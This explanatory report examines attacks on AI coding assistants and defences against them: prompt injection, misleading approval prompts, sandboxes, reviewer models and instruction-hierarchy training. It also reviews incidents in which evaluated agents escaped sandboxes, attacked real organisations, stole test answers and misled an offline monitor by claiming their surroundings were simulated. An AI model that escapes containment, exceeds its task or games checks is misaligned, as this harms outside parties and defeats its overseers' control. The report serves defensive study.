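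Nobody knows how many people ran the commands. Trend Micro refers to more than 2,000 victims, but that figure seems to come from the roughly 2,530 visits it counted, and some visitors probably left without running anything. Anvilogic's *MacSync Infostealer via ClickFix & Claude Artifact Abuse* (2026) cites a count of more than 15,600 people exposed to a related campaign, which doesn't show how many were infected either. Huntress documented only one infection in detail, in which somebody definitely ran the command.

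Trusting an AI tool can also protect people, as it did when Claude confirmed Demir's suspicion. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised phishing with 97.25% accuracy across 381 emails and raised no false alarms. Demir asked the model directly, whereas the victims of these campaigns read an answer that an attacker had arranged.

### How carefully do people read approval prompts?

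Users of Claude Code approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%, and the security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention.

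A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. If 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 99 of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but people can reject a plan simply because they want something different.

Anthropic's controlled experiment is better evidence. Through a research company, it paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

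The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic published these results to support making automatic review the default instead of approval prompts. The testers weren't protecting their own machines, so developers with real passwords at stake might be more careful. But the dangerous command was meant to be obvious, and a real attacker would try to disguise it. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the automatic reviewer blocked in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

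Adding human approval to the automatic review would have made almost no difference. The testers refused only six commands that the automatic reviewer had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937 and missed the other 110.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose the mode themselves, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

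Many people never see the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them turned off. In June 2026, about half of the people using the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Anthropic considers most of these rules broad enough to allow practically anything.

### Prompts that showed the wrong file

Even someone who reads every prompt can approve the wrong action if the prompt is misleading. On 8 July 2026, the cloud-security company Wiz published *GhostApproval*, which describes a weakness in six coding assistants.

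The attack uses a symbolic link, an entry in a folder that looks like a file but leads to a different file elsewhere on the machine. Attackers have misused such links for decades. In Wiz's demonstration, a project contained a link named like an ordinary settings file, and the project's documentation included an instruction to change those settings. When the assistant made the change, it altered a sensitive file outside the project, which could have given an attacker access to the machine.

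In Claude Code, the model wrote in its reasoning that the settings file was really something else, but the approval prompt mentioned only editing the settings file, leaving out what the user needed to know.

| Assistant | What the user saw | Status when Wiz published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name, before the change | Report rejected; newer versions show a warning |
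| Cursor | A prompt with the link's name, before the change | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name, before the change | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the change | Fixed |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the change | No fix announced |
| Augment | No prompt | No fix announced |

So only three of the six assistants misled users into approving the change. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file before the user could object, and Augment gave users no chance to object at all. A more attentive user could not have prevented the first write by any of these three.

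Anthropic rejected Wiz's report at first. It argued that the attack fell outside the threats Claude Code is meant to resist, because the user had agreed to trust the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that people can't give informed consent if the prompt names the wrong file. Wiz has the better argument, because the prompt exists to let the user judge what is about to happen.

Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added a warning about such links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz sent its report. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, so the warning may not have covered this case at first. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 onwards warn the user.

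### How much does one successful refusal show?

Human caution did work in AISI's test, where Demir recognised the malware and the maintainer refused it. AISI also credits good security practice and caution about AI-generated code.

Demir was much better placed to spot malware than someone facing an approval prompt. Demir had chosen to look at the project, could read the code and test it in a container, and had time to ask for a second opinion. A developer in the middle of a task may see only one short command after dozens of others. We therefore can't conclude from the low refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment that open-source reviewers are equally bad at spotting malware, or from Demir's success that developers read their prompts.

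Catching one attack also doesn't show that people catch most of them. If people caught only one such attack in five, they would still have a 20% chance of catching the first. The public record makes people look more reliable than they are because it omits attacks that nobody notices.

Luck played a large part in both the XZ Utils case and the AISI case. Freund was investigating slow logins, and Demir was looking for projects to add to a portfolio. Neither had any duty to check the code. Open-source software makes such luck more likely because anyone can examine the code, but a small project may go for months without a visitor examining it.

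AISI seems right that the margin was narrow in several cases, especially since people weren't the only obstacle. According to the reader's summary under Schneier's post, the Mythos 5 runs that went out of bounds failed because of human vigilance, GitHub's defences and the agents running out of tokens. With a larger token budget, the agent in the main run might have gone ahead with the new identity it was considering.

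## What can makers and users of coding assistants do?

The most dependable defences limit what a command can reach, so they still work when the model has been fooled. In a test of six coding assistants, blocking network access cut the rate of harmful effects caused by planted instructions from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the assistants completed much less of their legitimate work. Defences that rely on a model's judgement interrupt people less and have improved a lot, but determined attackers still get past them. It makes sense to combine the two, and to put the firm limits around whatever would be worst to lose.

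### Sandboxes and network limits

A harmful command may still run inside a sandbox, but the operating system stops it from changing files outside the permitted folders or contacting the attacker. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to limit both files and network connections. A hijacked assistant could send out any file it can read if its network connections weren't limited, and it could escape the sandbox and get network access that way if its file access weren't limited.

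Codex has network access turned off by default, and its sandbox usually confines it to the current project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code's sandbox also blocks the network by default and allows changes only inside the project, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that it lets commands read files. Unless the user also restricts reading, protection against data theft depends mostly on the network block.

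Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, tested built-in defences by switching them on and off. (A different team compared installing, testing and repairing a poisoned project.) The *HarnessSecurity-Bench* researchers gave Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Qwen Code and gptme ordinary programming tasks in projects that contained harmful instructions. Automatic checks recorded how much of the requested work each assistant completed and how many of the attacker's intended effects occurred, such as a leaked file or a deleted record.

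| Defence | Harmful effects, off → on | Requested work completed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Network blocked | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Limits on which files it may use | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Limits on add-on tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
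| Project marked as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Filter for injected text (gptme only) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |
| Review by another model instead of automatic approval | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |

The comparison within each row of the table is more informative than the comparison between defences, since only the defence changed within a row. The researchers wrote separate tasks and attacks for each defence, so the results can't be used to rank the defences. They also fixed the attacks in advance, and all six assistants ran the same model, GLM-5.2.

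Blocking the network stopped the assistants from doing some of the requested work, because some tasks needed a connection. Of the 162 checks on requested work that the assistants no longer passed, 161 involved a network connection. In one task, the assistant had to download a package to repair a project, but installing the package also sent data to the attacker, so the block prevented both the repair and the theft. Read-only mode had a similar problem because the assistant couldn't change files, but it suits a developer who only wants a project explained.

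File limits eliminated the harmful effects in Codex and gptme, made almost no difference in Qwen Code and made none in Claude Code. The attacks used helper programs to change files outside the permitted folders. The results probably differ because some limits apply to every program the assistant starts, while others apply only to the assistant's own editing tools. A file limit may therefore protect much less than a user expects.

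Lists of allowed or forbidden commands have gaps too. In one run, Qwen Code refused to start a malicious checking program because it wasn't on the allowed list. It then started the same program through Python, which was on the list. A list of forbidden commands did very well in the test, but it can only contain commands somebody thought of, and an attacker who knows the list can avoid them.

Many users won't have these protections switched on. The researchers studied 40 coding assistants and confirmed 205 cases in which a product had one of the security features they were studying. In 109 of those cases, the user had to turn the feature on.

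Letting an assistant reach only a few trusted websites is a compromise between full network access and none, but attackers can misuse a trusted site. Anthropic describes a malicious file that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic to work. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting any request that doesn't carry the session's own token. Many development teams would have to allow GitHub, which the agents in AISI's tests used to exchange messages and payloads.

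### What do strict limits cost?

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much strict limits hinder AI agents when no attacker is involved. They gave 12 models 89 tasks, first with full freedom and then under restrictions like those of a cautious company. Under the restrictions, the agents could reach only listed websites, could change only a small set of files and could not use administrator rights.

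Every model did worse, with success falling by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 (Claude Sonnet 5). The average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had by far the largest rise, while Claude Sonnet 5's was only 21%. Agents that failed because of the restrictions mostly ran out of time or handed in wrong solutions, and seldom stopped early to report that something was blocking them.

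Some of this loss may not occur on an ordinary laptop. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% when the researchers removed only its administrator rights, and to 53.9% when they added the file and network limits. In the same two steps, Grok 4.5's rate fell from 82.0% to 73.0%, then rose to 74.9%. A coding assistant on a laptop usually runs without administrator rights already, so adding a sandbox may lower its success rate by only a few points. Two models are too few to be sure of this, and Grok's costs kept rising at the second step.

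The researchers also didn't tell the agents about the restrictions, so when an agent ran into one, it saw only an unexplained error. Telling an assistant what it can't do might prevent some of the wasted effort. It wouldn't help with seven of the 89 tasks, because they required something the strictest rules forbade.

A sandbox can also save time. In Anthropic's internal use, it reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the assistant no longer had to ask before taking actions that couldn't reach anything important.

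### Credentials and disposable machines

A hijacked assistant can leak only the credentials it can reach. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine and keeps the user's login details outside it, in the computer's password store. The virtual machine gets a token that has limited powers and lasts for one session. Anthropic can cancel the token without affecting the user's login. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, a separate program holds the real GitHub login and checks where each change is going before using that login.

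Developers can apply the same idea by giving an assistant credentials that expire soon and allow only what the task needs. In the Trivy attack, limiting permissions would have helped more than early expiry. The attacker used a stolen token 19 minutes after taking it, so it would still have worked if it had expired after an hour, but without permission to change the repository, it would not have let the attacker delete the project's releases. Neither *HarnessSecurity-Bench* nor *Permission Denied* tested narrower credentials, so the argument for them rests mainly on incidents like this one. The main drawbacks are the setup work and the extra requests when a task needs more access than expected.

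Developers are best off running unknown code on a disposable machine with no passwords on it, such as a container or virtual machine that they delete afterwards. Demir took a similar precaution with the code from AISI's agent. A virtual machine usually isolates code better than a container because it has its own operating system.

This isolation has drawbacks. Companies often install security software to detect suspicious programs, but it couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. In the original design, a failure in the virtual machine also made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine and left only the code that the agent runs in it.

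A disposable machine also doesn't make the finished work safe, because a hijacked assistant can leave the harmful command in the project's source code. Someone still has to read the changes before the developer runs the project on a laptop.

### Treating instruction files and add-ons as code

A developer should treat an instruction or settings file like a program from the same source, and the assistant shouldn't load it until the user has decided to trust the project.

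Claude Code could apply a stranger's project settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed three such flaws, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, by making Claude Code read the settings only after the user accepts. This barely reduces the assistant's usefulness and doesn't depend on the model, so every maker of coding assistants should do it.

The question about trust protects only people who answer it correctly. Even the right answer may not be enough, because an assistant can ignore an untrusted project's settings and still follow harmful instructions elsewhere in the project. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Gemini CLI refused to start in projects marked as untrusted, which stopped every attack but also prevented it from doing any work. The other four assistants that offered the setting completed every requested task, but 50.4% of the harmful effects still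 occurred, down from 75.8%.

Teams should also review changes to instruction files as carefully as changes to code. If ambient-code had loaded its AI reviewer's instruction file from its own approved code instead of the pull request under review, hackerbot-claw's version would have been just another change to examine. Teams should check text that the assistant saves for later too, because an instruction planted in its memory can return in every session.

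A developer can lock each add-on to its approved version and also check that it comes from the expected publisher. Maloyan and Namiot describe a proposal in which publishers would sign the descriptions of their tools and no version could be changed. A signature check might have caught the altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, unless the attacker had the publisher's signing key.

These checks work best for add-ons installed on the developer's own machine. The owner of an add-on that runs on a remote server can change it at any time, and the user may never know. A genuine, unaltered add-on can also deliver a poisoned file. Anthropic's example is a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a stranger's documentation into the model's input.

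### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some researchers have designed agents in which text from a stranger can't add an action. The best known is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to find the next meeting's date in a document and add it to the calendar.

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that will read the document, extract a date and create a calendar entry.
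2. A separate model reads the document and returns the date. It has no tools, so it can't act on anything else the document says.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of information came from and applies fixed rules before every action, for example that text from a private file may not go to an outside address.

If the document also tells AI tools to email the user's contacts to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no step for sending email. The attacker can still supply a false date. CaMeL protects the choice of actions much better than the information those actions use, although its rules can block some dangerous uses of that information.

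*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six designs, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences. The simplest design lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. Another makes the agent settle its whole plan before it reads any untrusted text.

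These designs offer stronger guarantees than training does, but they limit what an agent can do. Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, with provable security. Davidovich and colleagues report that CaMeL lowered the task success rate by several percentage points and used 2.8 times as many tokens.

This protection would probably reduce a coding assistant's usefulness more. An assistant repairing a program often can't plan the repair until it has read the code and the error message, and a stranger may have written both. The planning model can't do much of the job without seeing them, but letting it see them removes the protection. A mixed design may be more practical. For example, a model without tools could read incoming bug reports and fill in a form with the affected version and file, and the coding assistant would see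 only the form.

Other systems check each tool call against fixed rules without changing the agent's design. One, Progent, largely preserved the agent's usefulness in its developers' tests. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested such systems against fixed sets of attacks that predate the defence. Those tests don't show how the systems would cope with an attacker who knows the rules and looks for a harmful action that they allow.

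### A second model as reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model sees only what the user wrote and the action the assistant is trying to take. Anthropic withholds the files the assistant has read and the assistant's own explanations, so a planted instruction can't reach the reviewer directly and a misled assistant can't persuade it to approve the action. If the assistant tries to follow a file's instruction to upload passwords, the reviewer sees only an upload that the user never requested. A separate filter scans incoming text and warns the assistant about anything that looks like an injection.

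The reviewer works in two stages. A quick check looks at every action, and in Anthropic's test it flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower check then re-examines the flagged actions, which reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. But the slower check also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick one had caught.

Together, the two stages missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. They also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as permitted by the user. For instance, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" had not given permission to overwrite the project's history.

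These figures are from launch, and the reviewer has since improved. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, attacked the reviewer and shared its successful attacks with Anthropic, which then changed the reviewer. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, so the changes did more than block the examples Apollo had shared.

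OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, called Auto-review, examines only requests to go outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 typical actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

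In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review refused 99.3% of artificial prompt injections designed to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure fell to 90.2% when the test included other harms, such as deleting files, though OpenAI considered many of the missed cases too minor to block. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the tool as a guarantee.

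Claude Code did much better than Codex in an outside comparison that Anthropic paid for. Trajectory Labs tried each of 72 prompt injections ten times per model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The test is weak evidence of how much auto mode itself helps, because only 0.09% of attempts, or about two of 2,160, succeeded against the same Claude models without any reviewer. Auto-review made a much clearer difference, since 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it. OpenAI has released a newer version of Auto-review since the test.

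*HarnessSecurity-Bench* suggests that the surrounding product matters as much as the reviewer. The researchers used the same small model to review requests from all six assistants. In Codex, 81.7% of the harmful effects still occurred, while in Qwen Code none did. But Qwen Code completed only half of the requested work, compared with 95.4% for Codex. The products probably differed in which actions they sent for review. Auto mode, for example, doesn't review changes to files inside the project, so its reviewer can't stop harmful ones.

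The Friendly Fire attack got past the automatic reviewers of both Claude Code and Codex because running a security checker looked like part of the task. An automatic reviewer is probably still better than a tired person who has been approving prompts all day, but Anthropic recommends that people check important changes to live systems themselves.

### Training models to rank instructions

Makers can also train a model to prioritize instructions by their source. The maker's standing instructions come first, then the user's request, then anything the model reads in a file or on a website. If this always worked, the model could use a planted sentence as information but would never follow it as an instruction.

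Maloyan and Namiot report that in early tests the training method SecAlign reduced successful attacks from 96% to 2%, and that StruQ, which also separates the request from the data, kept them below 2%. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that most published defences fail once attackers study them and adapt.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have since confirmed and qualified this conclusion in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They note that fixed attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025, and that attacks written by people now rarely work on the best ones. They had groups of AI agents search for new injections, with up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The table shows in how many scenarios each model resisted every attempt.

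| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 |

Models differ in how well they resist. Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 100 scenarios for the first 150 attempts when less capable Gemini models attacked it, but resisted 87 when it attacked itself. More capable models are therefore better at both resisting attacks and carrying them out, so training has to keep improving to maintain the same level of protection.

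The results don't show how often real attacks would succeed. The researchers turned off the filters that normally surround Gemini, and the injected instructions asked for harmless actions, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a request about tutoring. A model might well refuse the same trick if it led to an obvious theft. But an attacker could try to build a harmful result out of steps that each look harmless.

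Persistence also helped attackers against Claude Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's figures. In a test by Gray Swan, single attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to between 5% and 6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Anthropic concludes, as do Kurakin and colleagues, that a model's own resistance shouldn't be the only defence.

Training requires no work from the user, but it can make a model too likely to reject harmless instructions. Davidovich and colleagues cite a study, AgentDyn, in which some defences that blocked most attacks also kept agents from doing legitimate work. That would be a serious drawback in a coding assistant, which has to follow some instructions written by strangers.

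### One attack, layer by layer

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's staff with an email that looked like a colleague's ordinary request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The employee who received it ran the prompt. It mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

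| Layer | Would it have stopped this attack? |
|---|---|
| Sandbox that hides the credentials file | Yes, because Claude would have had nothing to send |
| Network limit | Yes, unless the outside address was on the permitted list |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | No, but the stolen credentials would have been worth less |
| Trust question and review of instruction files | No, because the instruction was in the prompt |
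| Separation of plans from untrusted text | Not by itself, because the plan came from the user's own message |
| Automatic reviewer | Possibly, if it had a firm rule against sending secrets out |
| Training to rank instructions by source | No, because the instruction had the user's authority |

Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment hold up in this situation. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because auto mode has since gained a category of actions, including sending secrets to outsiders, that the reviewer is never supposed to approve, even at the user's request. But the reviewer sometimes fails to recognise these actions, whereas the sandbox and the network limit apply whether or not anyone recognises them.

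More of the layers could have stopped the same instruction if it had been in a project's documentation. A trained model might have ignored it because it came from a file, a CaMeL-style plan would have had no step for sending credentials, and the reviewer would have seen an upload that nobody had asked for. The employee's cooperation removed those protections, so pasting in a stranger's prompt can be riskier than opening a stranger's file.

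### A short practical list

**If you receive an unexpected file or prompt:**

- Ask the supposed sender about it through a contact you already had, and don't reply to the message itself.
- Don't start by asking your everyday coding assistant for a summary. Use a disposable machine with no passwords and no network access, or an assistant that can't run commands.
- If your assistant asks whether you trust the folder, say no until you have looked at the instruction and settings files.
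- Read a prompt from someone else as carefully as you would read a script.
- If something has already run, disconnect the machine and replace its credentials from another one. Check the assistant's settings and memory as well, because deleting the file may not undo the changes.

**If you maintain a project and a stranger sends a pull request:**

- Read the changes before you or your assistant run them, including the tests, the build files and the instruction files. Running the tests was the task that most often set off hidden code in the experiments with Codex.
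- Give automatic checks on strangers' code no passwords and no permission to change the project.
- If an AI reviewer helps you, load its instructions from your own approved code, and don't let it merge anything.
- Give no weight to praise from accounts you don't know, and don't let anyone hurry you. Waiting for a second opinion is usually cheaper than removing a backdoor.

**If your company uses coding assistants:**

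- Make the sandbox compulsory. OpenAI does this for its own staff's use of Codex. It also allows connections to expected websites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.
- Keep important credentials off developers' machines, and give assistants narrow ones that expire.
- Approve add-ons centrally, and allow only the versions someone has checked.
- Use an automatic reviewer for actions outside the sandbox, but have a person approve changes to live systems.
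- Collect the assistants' logs somewhere the assistants can't change them, particularly if your security software can't see inside the sandbox.
- Test whether the limits work by planting a harmless instruction, and repeat the test after updates, since similar settings can protect very different things in different products.

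## What should those who run and test agents change?

People who run AI agents can stop an attack before it reaches anyone, unlike a developer who receives a malicious pull request. Operators should keep agents off the open internet unless a test requires it, watch each run as it happens, and check that every task can be completed by permitted means. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted much of this since July 2026. The three organizations have not settled how realistic a test can be without endangering strangers, and it is unclear who is legally responsible when an agent attacks someone its operators didn't mean to target.

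### What AISI changed

After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised three changes before restarting them. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, the institute has made all three with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing that week. It calls this work a first phase.

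The first change is to restrict internet access. AISI already used fine-grained controls on what agents could connect to in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, so agents told to attack something had looser limits than agents doing other work. AISI is now adding these controls to the ranges, and staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI admits that it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

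AISI also promised monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task while an evaluation is running. In July it had only general security monitoring.

The third change is to how AISI designs tests. Staff should now assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that each task is described correctly and that an agent can solve it as intended. This check should have caught the faulty prompt that put the entry point off limits.

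### New rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had relied largely on the configuration of its test environments, so a single mistake was enough to let an agent out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes several added safeguards. A new classifier checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before the harness carries them out, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation, and it has unreleased models try to break out so that staff can fix the weaknesses the models find.

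An outside firm, Irregular, built the tests behind all four of Anthropic's incidents. In one, the agent attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the match to human error, since the firm had believed no real organisation used the name. Testers could avoid this by using a web address reserved for examples, although an agent might then recognise the company as fictional.

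The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* treats the four incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. This is partly right, because one supplier's mistakes affected several models. Irregular also told OpenAI on 29 July about an incident involving OpenAI's models. But AISI deliberately allowed internet access in a test of its own, and a supplier's mistake doesn't explain why a model kept attacking after seeing signs that its target was real.

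Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. The rules apply to every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards.

| Problem in Anthropic's incidents | New rule for outside testers |
|---|---|
| A supposedly sealed environment had internet access | Allow no outside connection except to the model, and verify this before every evaluation |
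| The prompt wrongly stated that there was no internet access | Write limits as instructions, because a claim about the environment may be false |
| The prompt didn't say which systems were off limits | State which targets, actions and networks the agent may use |
| Some agents had no permitted way to finish | Confirm that the task has a solution |
| Nobody stopped the runs | Monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that leaves its scope |

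The second rule takes no extra effort and could help a lot. An order not to use the internet still applies if somebody has left a connection open. If the agent is instead falsely told that there is no internet, it has a reason to think that everything it reaches is simulated. Testers should also have the model try to escape the sandbox before the test, under close supervision and without internet access.

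These rules don't yet cover everyone who runs a model without cyber safeguards. Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 without those safeguards for defensive work, and in August the company was still writing similar practices for them. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

OpenAI made a similar change to training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the decision followed a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company built an offline environment and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between isolated tasks. Because a sandbox that contains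 one model may not contain the next, testers have to keep checking that their sandboxes are really offline.

Governments have published advice too. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published on 12 November, tells testers to use credentials they can quickly cancel and to practise emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. That warning fits what happened at AISI, where several agents attacked a route their prompt had forbidden. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help develop shared practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it isn't trying to impose requirements.

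### Fixing the training tasks

Containment limits what an agent can reach but doesn't change what it tries to do, so Anthropic also wants to remove training tasks that reward cheating or that a model can't solve honestly. In April 2026, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty and reinstated them only after repairs. Some flawed tasks still got through, sometimes because a human reviewer had dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm.

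To test the effect of such tasks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that bad training tasks can produce this kind of behaviour. But the experiment used a high concentration of them, so it doesn't show how much the smaller number in ordinary training contributed to the July incidents.

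### How well does monitoring work?

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents. The new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. The cyber classifiers in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the automatic reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked two of them.

An offline monitor, which reads the record after a run, did worse. It would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this claim. It caught the other incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise warn that models' invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

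A monitor that relies on an agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistakes. Testers can reduce this risk by also checking each action against the limits of the task. If those limits rule out public websites, connecting to one is a violation regardless of the agent's reasoning about the site. The reasoning is still worth reading because it can reveal a plan before the agent acts.

Anthropic built its live monitors after the incidents and then tested them on the same incidents, so the good result is weaker evidence that they would catch attacks that look different. Using a monitor during training could also teach a model to avoid setting it off. Anthropic says it modified the version used in training to avoid encouraging this.

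### Searching old runs and inviting outsiders in

Better monitoring of future runs doesn't show what earlier agents did, so AISI began searching about 40,000 past runs, and Anthropic urged other AI companies to do similar reviews.

A search of past runs can easily miss incidents, as Anthropic's first one did. It covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff found a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

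Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious or worse. This is fairly reassuring about serious incidents, but less so about minor ones.

METR (2026), which runs its own evaluations, reported on 31 August that an initial scan found no evidence of its agents hacking outsiders.

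METR is also the outside investigator in both sets of incidents. By 9 September, it had signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four cases. The agreement gives METR access to records from beyond the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. The first eight-week term was due to end in early November, but the two can extend it, and Anthropic says METR will get as much time as it needs. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by mid-October METR's researchers also had the same access to internal systems as employees, for safety reviews. AISI announced in August that it intended to have METR review its incident too, but had not yet settled the scope.

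Outside review is worthwhile because organisations can misjudge their own failures. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its first explanation of the incidents after less than six weeks. But METR needs the consent of the organisations it investigates, so they still influence how much it sees.

### Can a test be both safe and realistic?

AISI gave the models it tested internet access because human attackers can download tools and look up newly published flaws, and a model that can't do the same in a test may seem less dangerous than it is. If a company then releases that model with weak safeguards, underestimating the danger could harm far more people than one badly contained test.

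Security experts quoted in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) emphasised the danger to outsiders. They argued that the models with the strongest hacking abilities may need a completely sealed environment, because OpenAI's agents had got past ordinary network restrictions. Those agents compromised four services, including Hugging Face.

Open access is meant to make tests more accurate, but it can also distort the results. At AISI, agents in separate runs found each other's accounts and notes, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. A model that gets help or answers this way may look more capable than it is. Sealed tests can underestimate a model, but because open tests can also be inaccurate, the choice between them is less stark than it seems.

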